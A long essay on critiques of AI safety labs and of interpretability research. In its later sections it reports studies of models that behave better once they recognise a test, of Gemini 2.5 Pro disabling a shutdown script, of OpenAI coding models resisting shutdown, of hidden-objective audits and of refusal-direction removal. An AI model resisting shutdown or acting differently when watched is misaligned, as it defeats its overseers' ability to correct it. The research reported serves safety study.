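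Open Philanthropy had provided $20 million of Redwood's funding. Omega thought Redwood had produced too little good research for its budget, employed too few senior machine-learning researchers, communicated poorly with the wider field and had a work culture that burned people out. Only two of Redwood's papers had appeared at conferences, and much of its other work was either available only on the Alignment Forum or not available at all.

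Omega also suspected that Redwood's close ties to Open Philanthropy made an unbiased evaluation difficult. One of Open Philanthropy's chief executives sat on Redwood's board. The ties gave Redwood less reason to publish, since its main funder already knew what Redwood was doing. A commenter replied that funders often take board seats and that doing so is responsible.

The main example of wasted effort was a project on adversarial training, in which researchers search for inputs that make a model fail and then train it on those failures. Redwood wanted a language model that would never write about someone getting injured, even when people tried hard to make it do so. The model fell well short of this, sometimes failing even on randomly chosen prompts. Omega thought this was predictable because researchers had spent almost a decade trying to make image classifiers withstand barely visible changes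 to pictures, and even the best method known classified fewer than half of the altered pictures correctly on a standard test.

Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who had advised Redwood, replied that any ambitious project looks doomed once it has failed. He said people had predicted that many of his own most successful projects would fail. He thought Redwood had chosen a good problem but should have recognised within a month or two, rather than after several months, that its later attempts were not working. Nate Thomas, Redwood's chief executive, rejected the charge that his team had not done its reading, saying it had reviewed the literature and consulted experts before it started.

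Steinhardt's account partly supports Omega, because he said the team had once been stuck for weeks on a difficulty that the literature already described. Redwood had evidently read the papers without gaining a specialist's working knowledge. Omega then clarified that it had not meant to criticise the choice of problem.

On the larger question of management, Thomas agreed that Redwood's output was too low and called growing too quickly "the most important error that we've made so far". Holden Karnofsky and Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy had warned him about it several times. This complicates Omega's suspicion about the funder, because Open Philanthropy's staff had seen the main problem despite their ties to Redwood, although their warnings did not prevent it.

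### Corrections and counterproposals

Thomas objected to comparisons that used the full $20 million, because about a third of the money was for the shared office. Omega agreed that $14 million was the better figure. The correction affects Omega's claim that Redwood had 3.5 times as much funding as CHAI, the Berkeley university group, without producing 3.5 times as much. That ratio appears to include the office money, since $21 million over two years is about $10.5 million a year, against CHAI's $3 million. With $14 million, Redwood's yearly funding falls to $7 million and the ratio to about 2.3. But only around half of CHAI's researchers worked on the kind of risk that Redwood studied. If half of CHAI's money went to that work, the ratio would be about 4.7. The comparison therefore shows that Redwood was expensive, but not by how much.

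Another commenter corrected the claim that no other non-profit laboratory had received as much from Open Philanthropy as Redwood, pointing out that OpenAI received $30 million in 2017, when it was still a non-profit. A member of Omega replied that they had not known OpenAI was ever a non-profit, and amended the text. Some of the authors also raised their opinion of Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief technology officer, after Steinhardt called him a stronger researcher than most people with doctorates in machine learning.

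The complaints about work culture were harder to correct in public. Redwood's leaders privately disputed that they gave work culture low priority, and Thomas said he felt bad that some people had an unexpectedly bad experience, which he blamed partly on the rapid growth. Omega had to protect its sources, so readers could not judge individual cases. Soon after publication, it removed one allegation because its source explained that the incident had not happened at Redwood's office, a mistake outsiders could not have found without the source's help.

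A commenter who had spoken to several people about Redwood thought Omega had identified real problems but found it hard to know what anyone should do about them. The commenter proposed three fairly easy steps and hoped that future critiques would include a section on solutions. Omega had made some recommendations, such as standardising trial periods for new staff, and said it would consider adding more if it had time.

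Omega gave a fuller answer to someone who could not see how else a funder could have bought more good interpretability research with the money. It suggested supporting academics already doing such work, hiring experienced researchers away from less important problems, or giving 20 early-career researchers $100,000 each for a year and expanding the projects that went well. The last option would have cost $2 million, a seventh of what Redwood received for its own work. Omega also thought Redwood could have produced at least as much for $4–8 million. It did not confidently claim that any alternative would have done better, and nobody has tested them against Redwood's work.

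### The case against Conjecture

The second critique was harsher. In *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* (2023), Omega judged that Conjecture's public research, even taken together, did not meet the standard of a workshop paper, a short paper that needs less novelty than a full conference paper. Conjecture had grown from four employees in late 2021 to at least 22, which Omega considered too fast for a company without promising results. Omega also saw no clear plan for reconciling safety with investors' interests, and questioned whether the chief executive, Connor Leahy, was trustworthy.

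The evidence for the last charge varied greatly in quality. In 2019, Leahy, then an undergraduate, announced a replica of OpenAI's GPT-2. He reported a perplexity of 43.79 on a standard test, compared with 18.34 for the full-sized GPT-2 and 29.41 for the smallest version. Lower perplexity means that a model predicts real text better, so by these numbers, which anyone can check, the replica was much weaker than the original. However, Leahy had publicly explained his errors at the time, and Omega agreed that the project was impressive for a student.

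Omega also reported complaints from confidential sources that Conjecture had described itself differently to investors and to people in AI safety. A commenter who had talked to current and former staff had heard instead that Leahy was very direct with investors about wanting to reduce the risk from AI. Omega stood by its sources but could not reveal them, so readers had only the word of unnamed people for either account.

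Conjecture's leaders replied to a draft of the critique, and Omega published their reply in full. They called the critique "a hit piece, whether intentional or not" and declined to respond line by line, partly because some accusations lacked the details they needed to do so. They agreed that their research output had been weak and pointed out that they had already said so publicly. They also offered to help create a questionnaire about safety plans for every AI organisation to answer.

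They also suspected a breach of confidence, because they thought most of the critique drew on discussions they had held in August 2022 with a funder and about 15 people who recommended grants. Omega replied that more than 90% of it came from public information and the authors' own impressions. It nevertheless removed a reference to one conversation and some figures about Conjecture's growth plans, and softened the tone, especially about Leahy. It refused to rewrite the critique as a set of questions.

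Conjecture thought the attack on its reputation came from a disagreement about strategy. It opposed the development of superintelligence and objected that Omega recommended jobs at companies trying to build it. Omega had recommended only those companies' alignment teams, and said it shared some of Conjecture's concerns about them. The disagreement still affects advice on where to work, because someone who thinks a safety team mainly helps its company look responsible would not send a young researcher there, even if the team's papers were better than Conjecture's.

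### How soon should an ambitious group have results?

Commenters also disagreed about whether the research deserved such a severe judgment. One argued that Conjecture was looking for rare, large successes, and that critics who punish such groups for early failures will push everyone towards small, safe projects. Rohin Shah of DeepMind replied that anyone can say they are looking for rare successes, so a defender should give reasons to expect one from this particular team.

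In a calculation later added to its introduction to the series, Omega estimated that $10 million would pay for 33 person-years of work at $300,000 per employee. It thought this should be enough to produce a success or at least some instructive failures. But Conjecture had not yet done that much research. The commenter believed that only about eight people had worked on its public research, not all of them continuously. Eight people could have contributed at most 12 person-years in the year and a half or so before the critique. The calculation is better support for the complaint that Conjecture had hired too many people than for the complaint that its researchers had been unproductive.

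The same commenter thought that publicly advising people not to work somewhere required much stronger evidence than recommending the place. Shah disagreed, arguing that an organisation has every reason to praise itself and to correct mistakes in a negative review, while hardly anyone corrects mistakes in a positive one. Readers who demand more evidence for criticism than for praise therefore get a one-sided account. This argument persuaded the commenter, but they still wanted different wording. Omega also changed its advice. It continued to recommend most other safety organisations above Conjecture, but described the kind of person for whom Conjecture might be the best choice, such as someone excited by its new agenda who could work with little mentorship.

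### Should anonymous critics have to prove who they are?

After the second critique, another anonymous writer on the EA Forum argued that the community needed stronger safeguards for anonymous criticism. Omega had admitted that its authors might have something to gain, and the writer thought readers should know what it was. The writer also argued that people had a right to face their accusers, particularly when the accusations concerned character and outsiders could not verify them. The writer proposed that a small panel of trusted people from different organisations check anonymous critics' qualifications, funding and personal interests.

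Someone pointed out that the writer had created a throwaway account to criticise Omega, which suggested the fear of speaking openly was even more widespread than it had seemed. The writer saw no inconsistency and offered to go through such a check if one existed.

The proposed panel could have told readers whether Omega's authors worked for a competitor of Conjecture, which would have helped them decide how far to trust the confidential complaints. But it could not have established that the complaints were true without also talking to the sources. Readers did not need a panel to assess the GPT-2 figures.

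Anonymity also made the work harder to sustain. One of Omega's authors took the reaction to the Conjecture critique badly, and suspected that commenters would have phrased things differently if they had known who they were addressing. Omega struggled to recruit people for unpaid, anonymous work that was likely to provoke hostility. A forum user who strongly disagreed with both critiques offered to help with future ones, because the collapse of FTX had convinced them that organisations needed more scrutiny. Omega had announced that its next critique would be about Anthropic, but the series stopped, which a reader later said they were sorry about.

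### How the two critiques aged

Redwood switched its main research focus to AI control, and several large AI companies also took up the subject. Arb Research's 2025 entry on control lists Shlegeris among the researchers.

This outcome is evidence against Omega's view of the staff. Omega doubted that an organisation with so few senior machine-learning researchers would produce substantial results, and saw Shlegeris's limited experience in the subject as part of the problem. Steinhardt's higher opinion of him now looks more accurate. Omega also doubted that Redwood could rely on personal relationships to get its ideas adopted. Companies did adopt them, but it is unclear how much relationships and published work each contributed.

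The success of control does not show that Redwood spent its first $14 million well. Omega was criticising the research Redwood had produced by early 2023, and Thomas accepted that the rate of output was too low. He also said he expected most of Redwood's value to come from producing more per dollar in future, which seems to be roughly what happened. Omega was cautiously optimistic about Redwood's future too, and noted that many successful organisations had changed course at a similar size. Later papers also don't show how managers treated people who left.

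Conjecture's later record fits Omega's low opinion of its research more closely. In 2025, Arb Research listed Conjecture among organisations with no public technical output that year. By the time of the critique, Conjecture had moved to cognitive emulation, an agenda that aimed to build AI systems with human-like reasoning and limited abilities. Omega considered this extremely difficult and complained that Conjecture had published too little detail for anyone to evaluate it.

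The lack of output in 2025 could mean that agenda failed, but there are other possible explanations. Conjecture had one of the strictest secrecy policies of any AI company, so it may have obtained results without publishing them. It also sold products and talked to policymakers, and neither would appear in a list of technical research. The lack of output also isn't evidence of whether its chief executive was honest with investors, so it neither supports nor weakens the most serious accusations made by 2023.

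Omega predicted that Conjecture would probably struggle with its products, turn to training larger language models and so add to the race between AI companies. That prediction looks wrong so far, because Arb Research's 2025 survey of companies that build such models covers even fairly marginal ones and does not mention Conjecture.

### OpenAI's plan of 2022

Omega had left OpenAI to other critics, who already had a published plan to discuss. In *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), OpenAI said it aimed to build an AI system aligned well enough to help "solve all other alignment problems". It planned to train AI systems with human feedback, use those systems to help people evaluate work that was too difficult to judge unaided, and eventually have AI do alignment research itself. According to the text in *OpenAI's alignment plans*, the company thought it could probably build systems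 that would substantially advance such research "even without fundamentally new alignment ideas". It also promised to be open about how well its methods worked.

MIRI's leaders disagreed with OpenAI's plan but praised the company for publishing it. Rob Bensinger, writing on behalf of Yudkowsky and Soares, argued that writing a plan down makes a company state its crucial assumptions in one place, where people can notice if they conflict or if new evidence has overturned one. Yudkowsky's impression was that Anthropic and DeepMind had no plan, and MIRI challenged them to publish one. It also challenged readers to write their own critiques of OpenAI's plan before MIRI published its view.

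One reader's response, *OpenAI's Alignment Plan is not S.M.A.R.T*, applied a checklist from management theory under which good goals are specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. The table lists the main objections alongside later developments.

| Criterion | Objection to the plan | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | Nobody has defined "value aligned" or "follow human intent" precisely enough to program | OpenAI has a written specification of how its models should behave |
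| Measurable | No good way exists to quantify either aim | Tests measure how often models cheat or break rules, but could miss deliberate deception |
| Achievable | An AI able to do alignment research would probably be able to do dangerous things too | AI helps with some research without being lethal; the hardest problems remain untested |
| Relevant | Success would not stop someone else from building a dangerous AI | Still open |
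| Time-bound | The plan gives no dates and no criteria for moving from one part to the next | OpenAI set a four-year deadline in 2023, then closed the team in 2024 |

The checklist works well for finding gaps, but a gap does not show that a plan will fail. A research group may have to begin before it can define its goal, and OpenAI had titled its text an "approach" rather than a plan. The critic acknowledged this and replied that OpenAI had therefore chosen the wrong subject.

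A more damaging objection was to the order of the three parts. The critic thought the first two would make AI more capable, and so bring danger closer, while only the third could offset the harm. If so, stopping before the third part would be worse than never starting. The plan also included very little about how many people and how much computing power each part would get.

The critique was weakest on motives. The critic suggested that OpenAI might be "alignment-washing", meaning that it used safety research as cover, the way polluters use environmental advertising. The critic's evidence was that OpenAI applied the word "alignment" to matters such as biased answers, when the critic thought the aim should be to stop AI from killing everyone. A commenter, evidently Paul Christiano, replied that the term had covered more than preventing extinction since its first uses by the computer scientist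 Stuart Russell and by MIRI. The critic then narrowed the claim to some of what OpenAI called alignment, which the critic said was really an improvement in ability.

Another reader said one would also expect a vague plan from a company that sincerely wanted to solve the problem and had published what it had so far. The critic agreed that the accusation was very speculative and said that much of the private evidence for it was a personal assessment of OpenAI's chief executive.

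### From Superalignment to safety cases

OpenAI addressed two of the complaints, the lack of a deadline and the lack of committed resources, when it created the Superalignment team in July 2023. It gave the team four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence and promised it a share of the company's computing power.

The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. The critic's worries about resources and management's commitment to the plan therefore look justified. The objection that an AI system could not do the alignment research that mattered remains untested, because OpenAI dissolved the team before anyone could find out.

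By 2025, OpenAI, the company MIRI had praised, no longer had a public alignment plan. Google DeepMind and Anthropic now had what MIRI had asked for, and Arb Research linked to a plan from Google DeepMind and several documents from Anthropic.

OpenAI continued to describe its general attitude in *How we think about safety and alignment*, which favours small steps and constant measurement over working backwards from an imagined end state, and warns against assuming that lessons from earlier models will apply to later ones. *Hello World*, the first post on a blog for OpenAI's alignment researchers, said the company would publish sketches and early ideas that it would otherwise have kept private. Publishing them partly keeps the 2022 promise of openness, but a collection of findings does not explain what the company intends to do if its methods stop working.

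OpenAI's newer documents are much more specific about containing models. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a central system that can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. The document also requires safety cases, which are arguments from evidence that a system is safe enough, and a review before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release. The 35-second limit would easily satisfy the S.M.A.R.T. checklist, but it limits the damage from a model that misbehaves, whereas the 2022 plan was about making models that don't misbehave.

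The same document reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days in autumn 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. The critic had doubted that OpenAI's chief executive would stop capabilities work if the alignment team asked. The pause shows that the company will stop briefly after a security failure. But the critic was imagining a finding that the alignment methods themselves did not work, which would be harder to act on and which a short pause would not fix.

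### Scorecards and an inside look at Anthropic

Some critics now compare companies by scoring them. The 2025 shallow review averages ratings by SaferAI, the Future of Life Institute and the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman. Anthropic had the highest average, 51%, followed by OpenAI with 33% and Google DeepMind with 27%. The ranking is useful to someone choosing between employers, but an average can hide disagreement. Ratings of 90%, 50% and 13% have the same average as three ratings of 51%, but they would suggest that the raters were measuring different things.

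Scorecards also depend heavily on what companies disclose. METR had better access for its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), which examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. METR considered examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If other companies' private evidence is similar, scores based on public documents will tend to be too generous.

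METR's best guess was that Anthropic's conclusion was correct. It based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on the company's safeguards and alignment training. That basis weakens as models become more capable. METR also lacked confidence that its methods would have detected a higher risk, so its agreement offers little reassurance.

A month later the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised a public statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026). The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitments to pause, and counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

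The statement and METR's review can both be right. METR assessed the danger from the models that Anthropic had in July, while the statement is mostly about where the company is heading. Anthropic can also have the best safety score of five companies and still be unsafe, because a ranking only compares companies and doesn't measure whether any of them is safe enough. The statement's claims about dropped commitments are the easiest to check. Whether Anthropic is "racing" depends on what it would do if its competitors slowed down, which outsiders cannot easily observe.

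The number of signatures is weaker evidence than it may seem. The signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster, so they probably had different reasons for objecting to Anthropic.

### Access, names and the right of reply

The critics differed in what they could see, whether they gave their names and how the organisations took part.

| Critique | Evidence available to the critics | Who signed | Part played by the organisation |
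|---|---|---|---|
| Omega on Redwood | Public work, some unpublished research, conversations with staff | Nobody | Corrected a draft and replied in public |
| Omega on Conjecture | Public work and confidential accounts | Nobody | Answered a draft; Omega printed the answer |
| MIRI's challenge to Anthropic and DeepMind | Personal impressions of the companies | Bensinger, for Yudkowsky and Soares | Saw no draft |
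| S.M.A.R.T. critique of OpenAI | OpenAI's public posts | One forum user | Could reply in the comments |
| Scorecards | Mostly public documents | Named raters | Varies by rater |
| METR on Anthropic | The risk report and some withheld examples | METR | Shared non-public material |
| Statement on Anthropic | Mainly the company's public conduct | More than 1,000 people | Could respond in public |

Names let readers look for conflicts of interest. Arb Research's 2025 list includes Dan Hendrycks, who founded the Center for AI Safety, as an adviser to xAI, a competitor of Anthropic. This does not refute the statement, but a reader can take it into account. Omega's readers could not check for such interests, although Omega had warned them that they might exist.

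Reviewers usually need an organisation's cooperation to get greater access, which could make them reluctant to offend it. METR's sharp criticism of the risk report suggests that it was not reluctant in that case. Omega got some of its information from people who spoke in confidence, so it depended less on the organisations, but readers had to trust it more.

The anonymous critics were the most careful about showing drafts to the people they criticised. When a reader asked why MIRI had not shown Anthropic and DeepMind a draft before saying they had no plan, another forum user objected to making this a rule. The user said that, in their experience, it doubled or tripled the work of writing about an organisation and had several times kept important things from being said. Rob Bensinger agreed that sharing drafts should remain optional, and thought people should feel freer to make mistakes in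 public and let others correct them.

His critic answered that MIRI was a poor example of a nervous author. Its staff were paid for their work and were taken seriously even when they were wrong, so a mistaken claim from them could silence less prominent people who disagreed. This seems right for the claim in question. A company's staff know whether it has an internal plan and outsiders do not, so one email might have settled it. Sharing a draft would have helped much less with the S.M.A.R.T. critique, which judged a text that anyone could read.

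## Were the critics of interpretability right?

Criticism of interpretability can be tested more fully than criticism of any single organisation. Critics published detailed objections in 2023, one of them later gave probabilities for what would happen next, and researchers have since run many of the experiments the critics wanted. Soares's doubts about interpretability after a sharp left turn still can't be tested, but the 2023 critics were writing about tools that already existed. They were mostly right about sparse autoencoders, the most popular of those tools, but their broader doubts about looking inside models have held up less well.

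A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a simpler network trained on a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers that the model's layers produce as it processes text. A single number rarely means much, because the model uses it for many purposes. The SAE is trained to represent each list as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of many thousands, and to rebuild the list from them. Researchers read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and guess what it represents, such as a particular bridge or insincere praise. They can also turn the feature up or down and see how the model's output changes. The rebuilt list is never exact, so the features leave out some of what the model is doing.

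### Casper's demand for useful tools

In the Engineer's Interpretability Sequence, a 2023 series of 12 posts that he later extended, MIT researcher Stephen Casper argued that the point of interpretability is to find faults in AI systems. He therefore wanted people to judge it like other engineering tools, by whether it does a useful job better than the alternatives. He thought exploratory research was valuable but took up too much of the field's effort.

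One of Casper's examples was a 2017 paper that explained individual neurons in an image classifier by generating pictures that activated them strongly, then checked the explanations against photographs that did the same. He asked why people should not just use the photographs, since a later study had found that photographs helped people predict a neuron's response better than generated pictures did. A commenter replied that a generated picture can show which part of a photograph activates the neuron. Casper accepted this but still wanted a comparison on a real task.

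Another example came from a study of the smallest version of GPT-2. The researchers examined sentences in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives something to a person the model has to name. They concluded that the model lists the names, drops any that appear twice and answers with the remaining one. Casper tried a sentence in which Alice reminds Bob that it is Charlie's birthday and that Charlie wants roller skates, so Bob gives the skates to someone. Dropping the repeated names leaves Alice, but GPT-2 correctly answered Charlie. The researchers had therefore explained only how the model handles one type of sentence, rather than the general ability they had named.

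Casper also objected that people were working out these explanations by hand, on tasks simple enough for a person to guess the mechanism. He thought interpretability could work on large models only if researchers automated this step. This advice looks good in hindsight, since some teams now have AI agents investigate models.

### Ten predictions about one paper

On 5 May 2024, Casper predicted what Anthropic's next paper on SAEs would contain. The paper came out later that month and applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model at the time. The table condenses his predictions from the question *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* on the forecasting site Manifold, and gives the outcomes as he assessed them in *EIS XIII* (2024).

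| Prediction | Probability | Did the paper do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Have people judge whether features look meaningful | 99% | Yes |
| Turn hand-picked features up or down | 95% | Yes |
| Give a hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| Fine-tune a model through its SAE features and beat standard methods | 20% | No |
| Show that a model loses unforeseen harmful abilities while the SAE is active | 20% | No |
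| Find and fix a harmful behaviour that appeared in the SAE's training data | 25% | No |
| Find and fix a new fault that did not appear in that data | 5% | No |
| Detect unusual inputs by how badly the SAE rebuilds them | 15% | No |
| Train a model to withstand disturbances to its SAE features | 10% | No |
| Make arbitrary changes to a model, without choosing convenient ones | 5% | No |

Everything Casper had rated above 50% happened, and nothing he had rated below 50% did. The first three predictions were easy because, as he pointed out, researchers had already done all three things. The other seven are more informative. In most of them, SAEs had to compete with existing methods.

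Casper then scored the paper against his forecast. It gained 1 − *p* points for each thing it did and lost *p* points for each thing it did not do, where *p* is the probability he had given that thing. The total is the number of things the paper did minus the number he had expected, or 3 − 3.74 = −0.74. He concluded that the paper had underperformed.

The score only weakly supports that conclusion. The probabilities of the last seven items add up to one, so Casper expected one success on average and saw none. If the seven were independent, his probabilities gave about a 33% chance of no successes. The method also gives the same score to a paper that never tries a comparison and to one that tries it and loses, so it partly measures what Anthropic chose to write about.

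Casper's complaint about missing comparisons does not depend on the score. When a commenter asked whether turning features up and down already counted as a practical use, Casper replied that a fair test would start with a list of changes chosen in advance and compare SAEs with the many other ways of making them. He admitted this would be awkward, because SAEs need a lot of computing power before anyone can use them. Another commenter thought he was too harsh, since it was important to learn whether the method worked on a large model and outsiders could not run that experiment.

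Casper also wondered whether Anthropic's interpretability work was better explained by "safety washing" than by practical safety research. He noted that people had told policymakers that interpretability was solved. Commenters traced this claim to letters from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz to the British parliament and the US president, and pointed out that Anthropic's researchers had publicly said the opposite. Casper called these points basically fair but still thought Anthropic's broad claims about its results encouraged the misunderstanding. His evidence shows that Anthropic promoted its work heavily, but reveals much less about why the company did the research.

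Manifold users bet on whether at least eight of the ten things would happen by 26 May 2025 in a model about as good as Claude 3 Sonnet, and the question resolved "no". This result is weak evidence about SAEs, because up to four of the seven harder things could have happened and the answer would still have been "no".

Casper later became more optimistic. In October 2024 he gave a 60% chance that the next SAE paper from a leading company would find and fix a harmful behaviour as well as standard methods could. Rohin Shah of DeepMind objected that what counts as the "next paper" depends on how a team divides its results into papers, and that his colleagues might publish a negative result. They published one the following year, and Casper's original criticism has proved more accurate than his later forecast.

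### Segerie's attack on the theories of impact

Casper wanted better interpretability research, while Charbel-Raphaël Segerie doubted most of the reasons for doing it. Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, had published a long list of ways interpretability might make AI safer. Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) began with that list and rejected nearly everything on it. He wrote that he had erred on the side of making his claims too strong, so that readers could dispute specific points.

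Segerie's general objection was that researchers should pursue each aim on the list separately, using whatever method works best for it, instead of expecting one field to achieve them all. This resembles Casper's standard, but Segerie applied it to the reasons for doing the research as well as its results.

Some supporters hoped that understanding today's networks would help people predict what future ones will do. Segerie replied that interpretability researchers had mostly explained behaviour after someone had observed it. Richard Ngo disagreed strongly in a comment on Segerie's essay, arguing that big scientific breakthroughs open up possibilities that are very hard to imagine beforehand. This is a good reason not to abandon a young field, but it applies to almost any basic research, so it does not help a funder decide how much money interpretability deserves. Researchers have since made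 some successful predictions by studying models' internals. For example, they found that a model's refusals depended on a single direction in its activations, and correctly predicted that removing it would make the model comply with harmful requests. However, that prediction was about an existing model, and Segerie was discussing future ones.

Segerie also disputed the hope that researchers could audit models for deception by looking inside them. Samuel Marks of Anthropic later made a strong case for this approach, arguing that some mechanisms are hard to tell apart by behaviour alone. For example, one model might report what it calculates to be true, while another reports whatever its user believes. They give the same answers whenever the user is right, and researchers may not have enough reliable cases where the user is wrong. Researchers would not need those cases if they could see which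 mechanism produced an answer.

Anthropic tested a version of this idea in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). It trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams, who did not know what it was, to investigate. Anthropic reported that three teams found the objective, using methods that included SAEs, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. This is better evidence that people can audit a model for hidden aims than Segerie had in 2023. It is weaker evidence for interpretability, because searching the training data by meaning also worked well. The data included some obviously suspicious documents, which might be absent in a real case.

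Segerie also rejected "microscope AI", the idea of learning from a network's knowledge instead of letting it act. He later made an exception for a 2023 study of the chess program AlphaZero, in which researchers extracted unfamiliar chess concepts from the network and used them to improve the play of skilled humans. Casper thought this might be the most impressive interpretability research so far. The study shows that people can learn new things from a network this way, but not that doing so makes a dangerous system safer.

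*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* also warns that successful interpretability could help people build more capable AI. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has given a commercial reason to take this seriously, arguing that companies cannot use AI in some areas because nobody can see how it reaches its decisions. One example is mortgage lending, where the law requires lenders to explain their decisions. A tool that solved this problem would probably spread AI to more high-stakes work, and the safety of doing so would depend on how reliable the explanations were.

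Other sceptics were more cautious. In the December 2023 debate *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, one participant said that current work was very far from useful and failed to explain much of what models could do, but that it was hard to be confident a new field would not work. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, a later reply to Segerie, called his essay largely well argued but rejected its conclusion. The cautious position has proved the safest, although it gave researchers less to test.

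### DeepMind compares SAEs with a simpler method

Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on SAEs. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from the team published the kind of test Casper had asked for. They compared SAEs with a linear probe on a practical task, detecting whether a user intends harm. A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each number in a model's activations.

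The researchers used Gemma 2, an open Google model with nine billion parameters. They trained the classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from different sources. Some test prompts contained jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to accept a harmful request) that had not appeared in training. Others contained harmful text in a harmless task, such as finding synonyms for its key words. A classifier that had only learned to recognise alarming words would fail on these.

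They expected SAEs to have an advantage on the unfamiliar prompts because a classifier that uses only a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in the training data than a linear probe, which can use everything.

The linear probe instead generalized better than the SAE features. It scored 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. A score of 1.0 means ranking every harmful prompt above every harmless one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The best single SAE feature failed to separate even the training prompts well. A combination of about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Retraining the SAEs on conversations closed only about half the gap.

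Part of the problem was that the SAEs lost relevant information. When the researchers trained a linear probe on activations reconstructed by the original SAE, its score fell by only 0.0018 on familiar test prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The lost information therefore mattered more on unfamiliar prompts, where a safety monitor would need it most.

SAEs did help in one way, by revealing that all the questions in an early version of the data were harmless, while the harmful examples were all instructions. A classifier could therefore have scored well by looking for question marks. The researchers corrected this before the comparison, which also helped the linear probe. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that they could also spot this sort of flaw with simpler methods. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers,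 who had wanted SAEs to win, recalled being repeatedly "tricked by promising results for SAEs" that disappeared once they found a strong alternative.

A commenter thought the DeepMind test was unfair. The researchers had started with a human concept, harmful intent, and looked for it in the model, but SAEs are meant to find the concepts the model itself uses. If the model's own concept is slightly different, a probe trained on human labels will match those labels better than an SAE will. The commenter suggested testing whether SAEs could predict what the model would do next, such as whether it would refuse.

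This objection limits what the experiment proves. Smith and colleagues acknowledged that even an ideal SAE might perform worse than the probe if harmful intent is not a simple combination of the model's concepts. But a company that wants to block harmful requests needs a tool that detects harmful intent as people understand it, and the probe did this almost perfectly with little compute. The team concluded that the field had probably invested too much in SAEs and made basic research on them a lower priority. They still recommended SAEs for exploring mysterious behaviour.

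### A change of direction

By the end of 2025, Nanda's team had also given up its wider ambition. Nanda told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that the field's most ambitious vision, a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking, was probably dead. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published that December, urged researchers to stop treating complete reverse engineering as the main goal. It recommended choosing a problem that matters for safety, finding a measurable task that stands in for it, and trying the simplest methods first.

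The team's leading example was Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, because it had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations on a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction associated with being tested. When they subtracted that direction while the model was running, the rate rose to about 8%.

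This is probably the best case so far of researchers using a model's internals to find a problem that ordinary tests had missed. Google DeepMind's researchers could not think of an alternative they expected to work better. The subtraction itself might have caused some of the bad behaviour. They thought this unlikely, but said anyone using the method should check for it.

The case partly supports both sides. It counts against Segerie's view that other methods would serve nearly every safety aim better. But SAEs, despite years of work, did no better than a direction taken from a single pair of prompts, and Anthropic's researchers only partly understood what was happening inside the model. Google DeepMind therefore classed the work as using a model's internals without interpreting them. Supporters of interpretability who cite this success are defending something much broader than the reverse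 engineering that Casper and Segerie criticised.

The team sometimes did not need to examine a model's internals. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a shutdown script in a test, the researchers read its written reasoning and found confusion about whether to finish the task or allow the shutdown. After they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. Another group found that some OpenAI coding models still occasionally resisted shutdown, so the explanation may not apply to every model.

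Ngo objected to the new approach much as he had objected to Segerie. He wrote that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their discoveries would change the world, and that demanding results within ten years drives people away from important science. Shah replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Chris Potts of Stanford University wrote that even if he thought practical experiments were a better investment than analysis, he would still hope that someone else was taking the opposite view. The DeepMind team agreed that part of the field should keep doing curiosity-driven work, but thought that such work already attracted too many people.

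*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects more specifically that researchers who keep only the methods that beat simple alternatives on current tasks may discard methods that produce understanding but are not yet useful. This is a drawback of Casper's standard. However, researchers who wait for understanding to become useful also need a way to tell whether they are making progress, and they can easily misjudge it. For much of 2024, for example, DeepMind's team measured progress by how accurately SAEs rebuilt activations from few features, and later said it had learned little from this about whether SAEs were useful.

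### Anthropic's circuit tracing

The strongest evidence for the ambitious approach came from circuit tracing, a method that Anthropic researchers published in March 2025 and applied to Claude 3.5 Haiku. SAEs show which features are active, but not how one leads to another. The researchers trained a related tool, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the steps between layers using readable features. They then graphed how those features influenced each other and the model's next word, and removed the less important connections so that people could read the graph.

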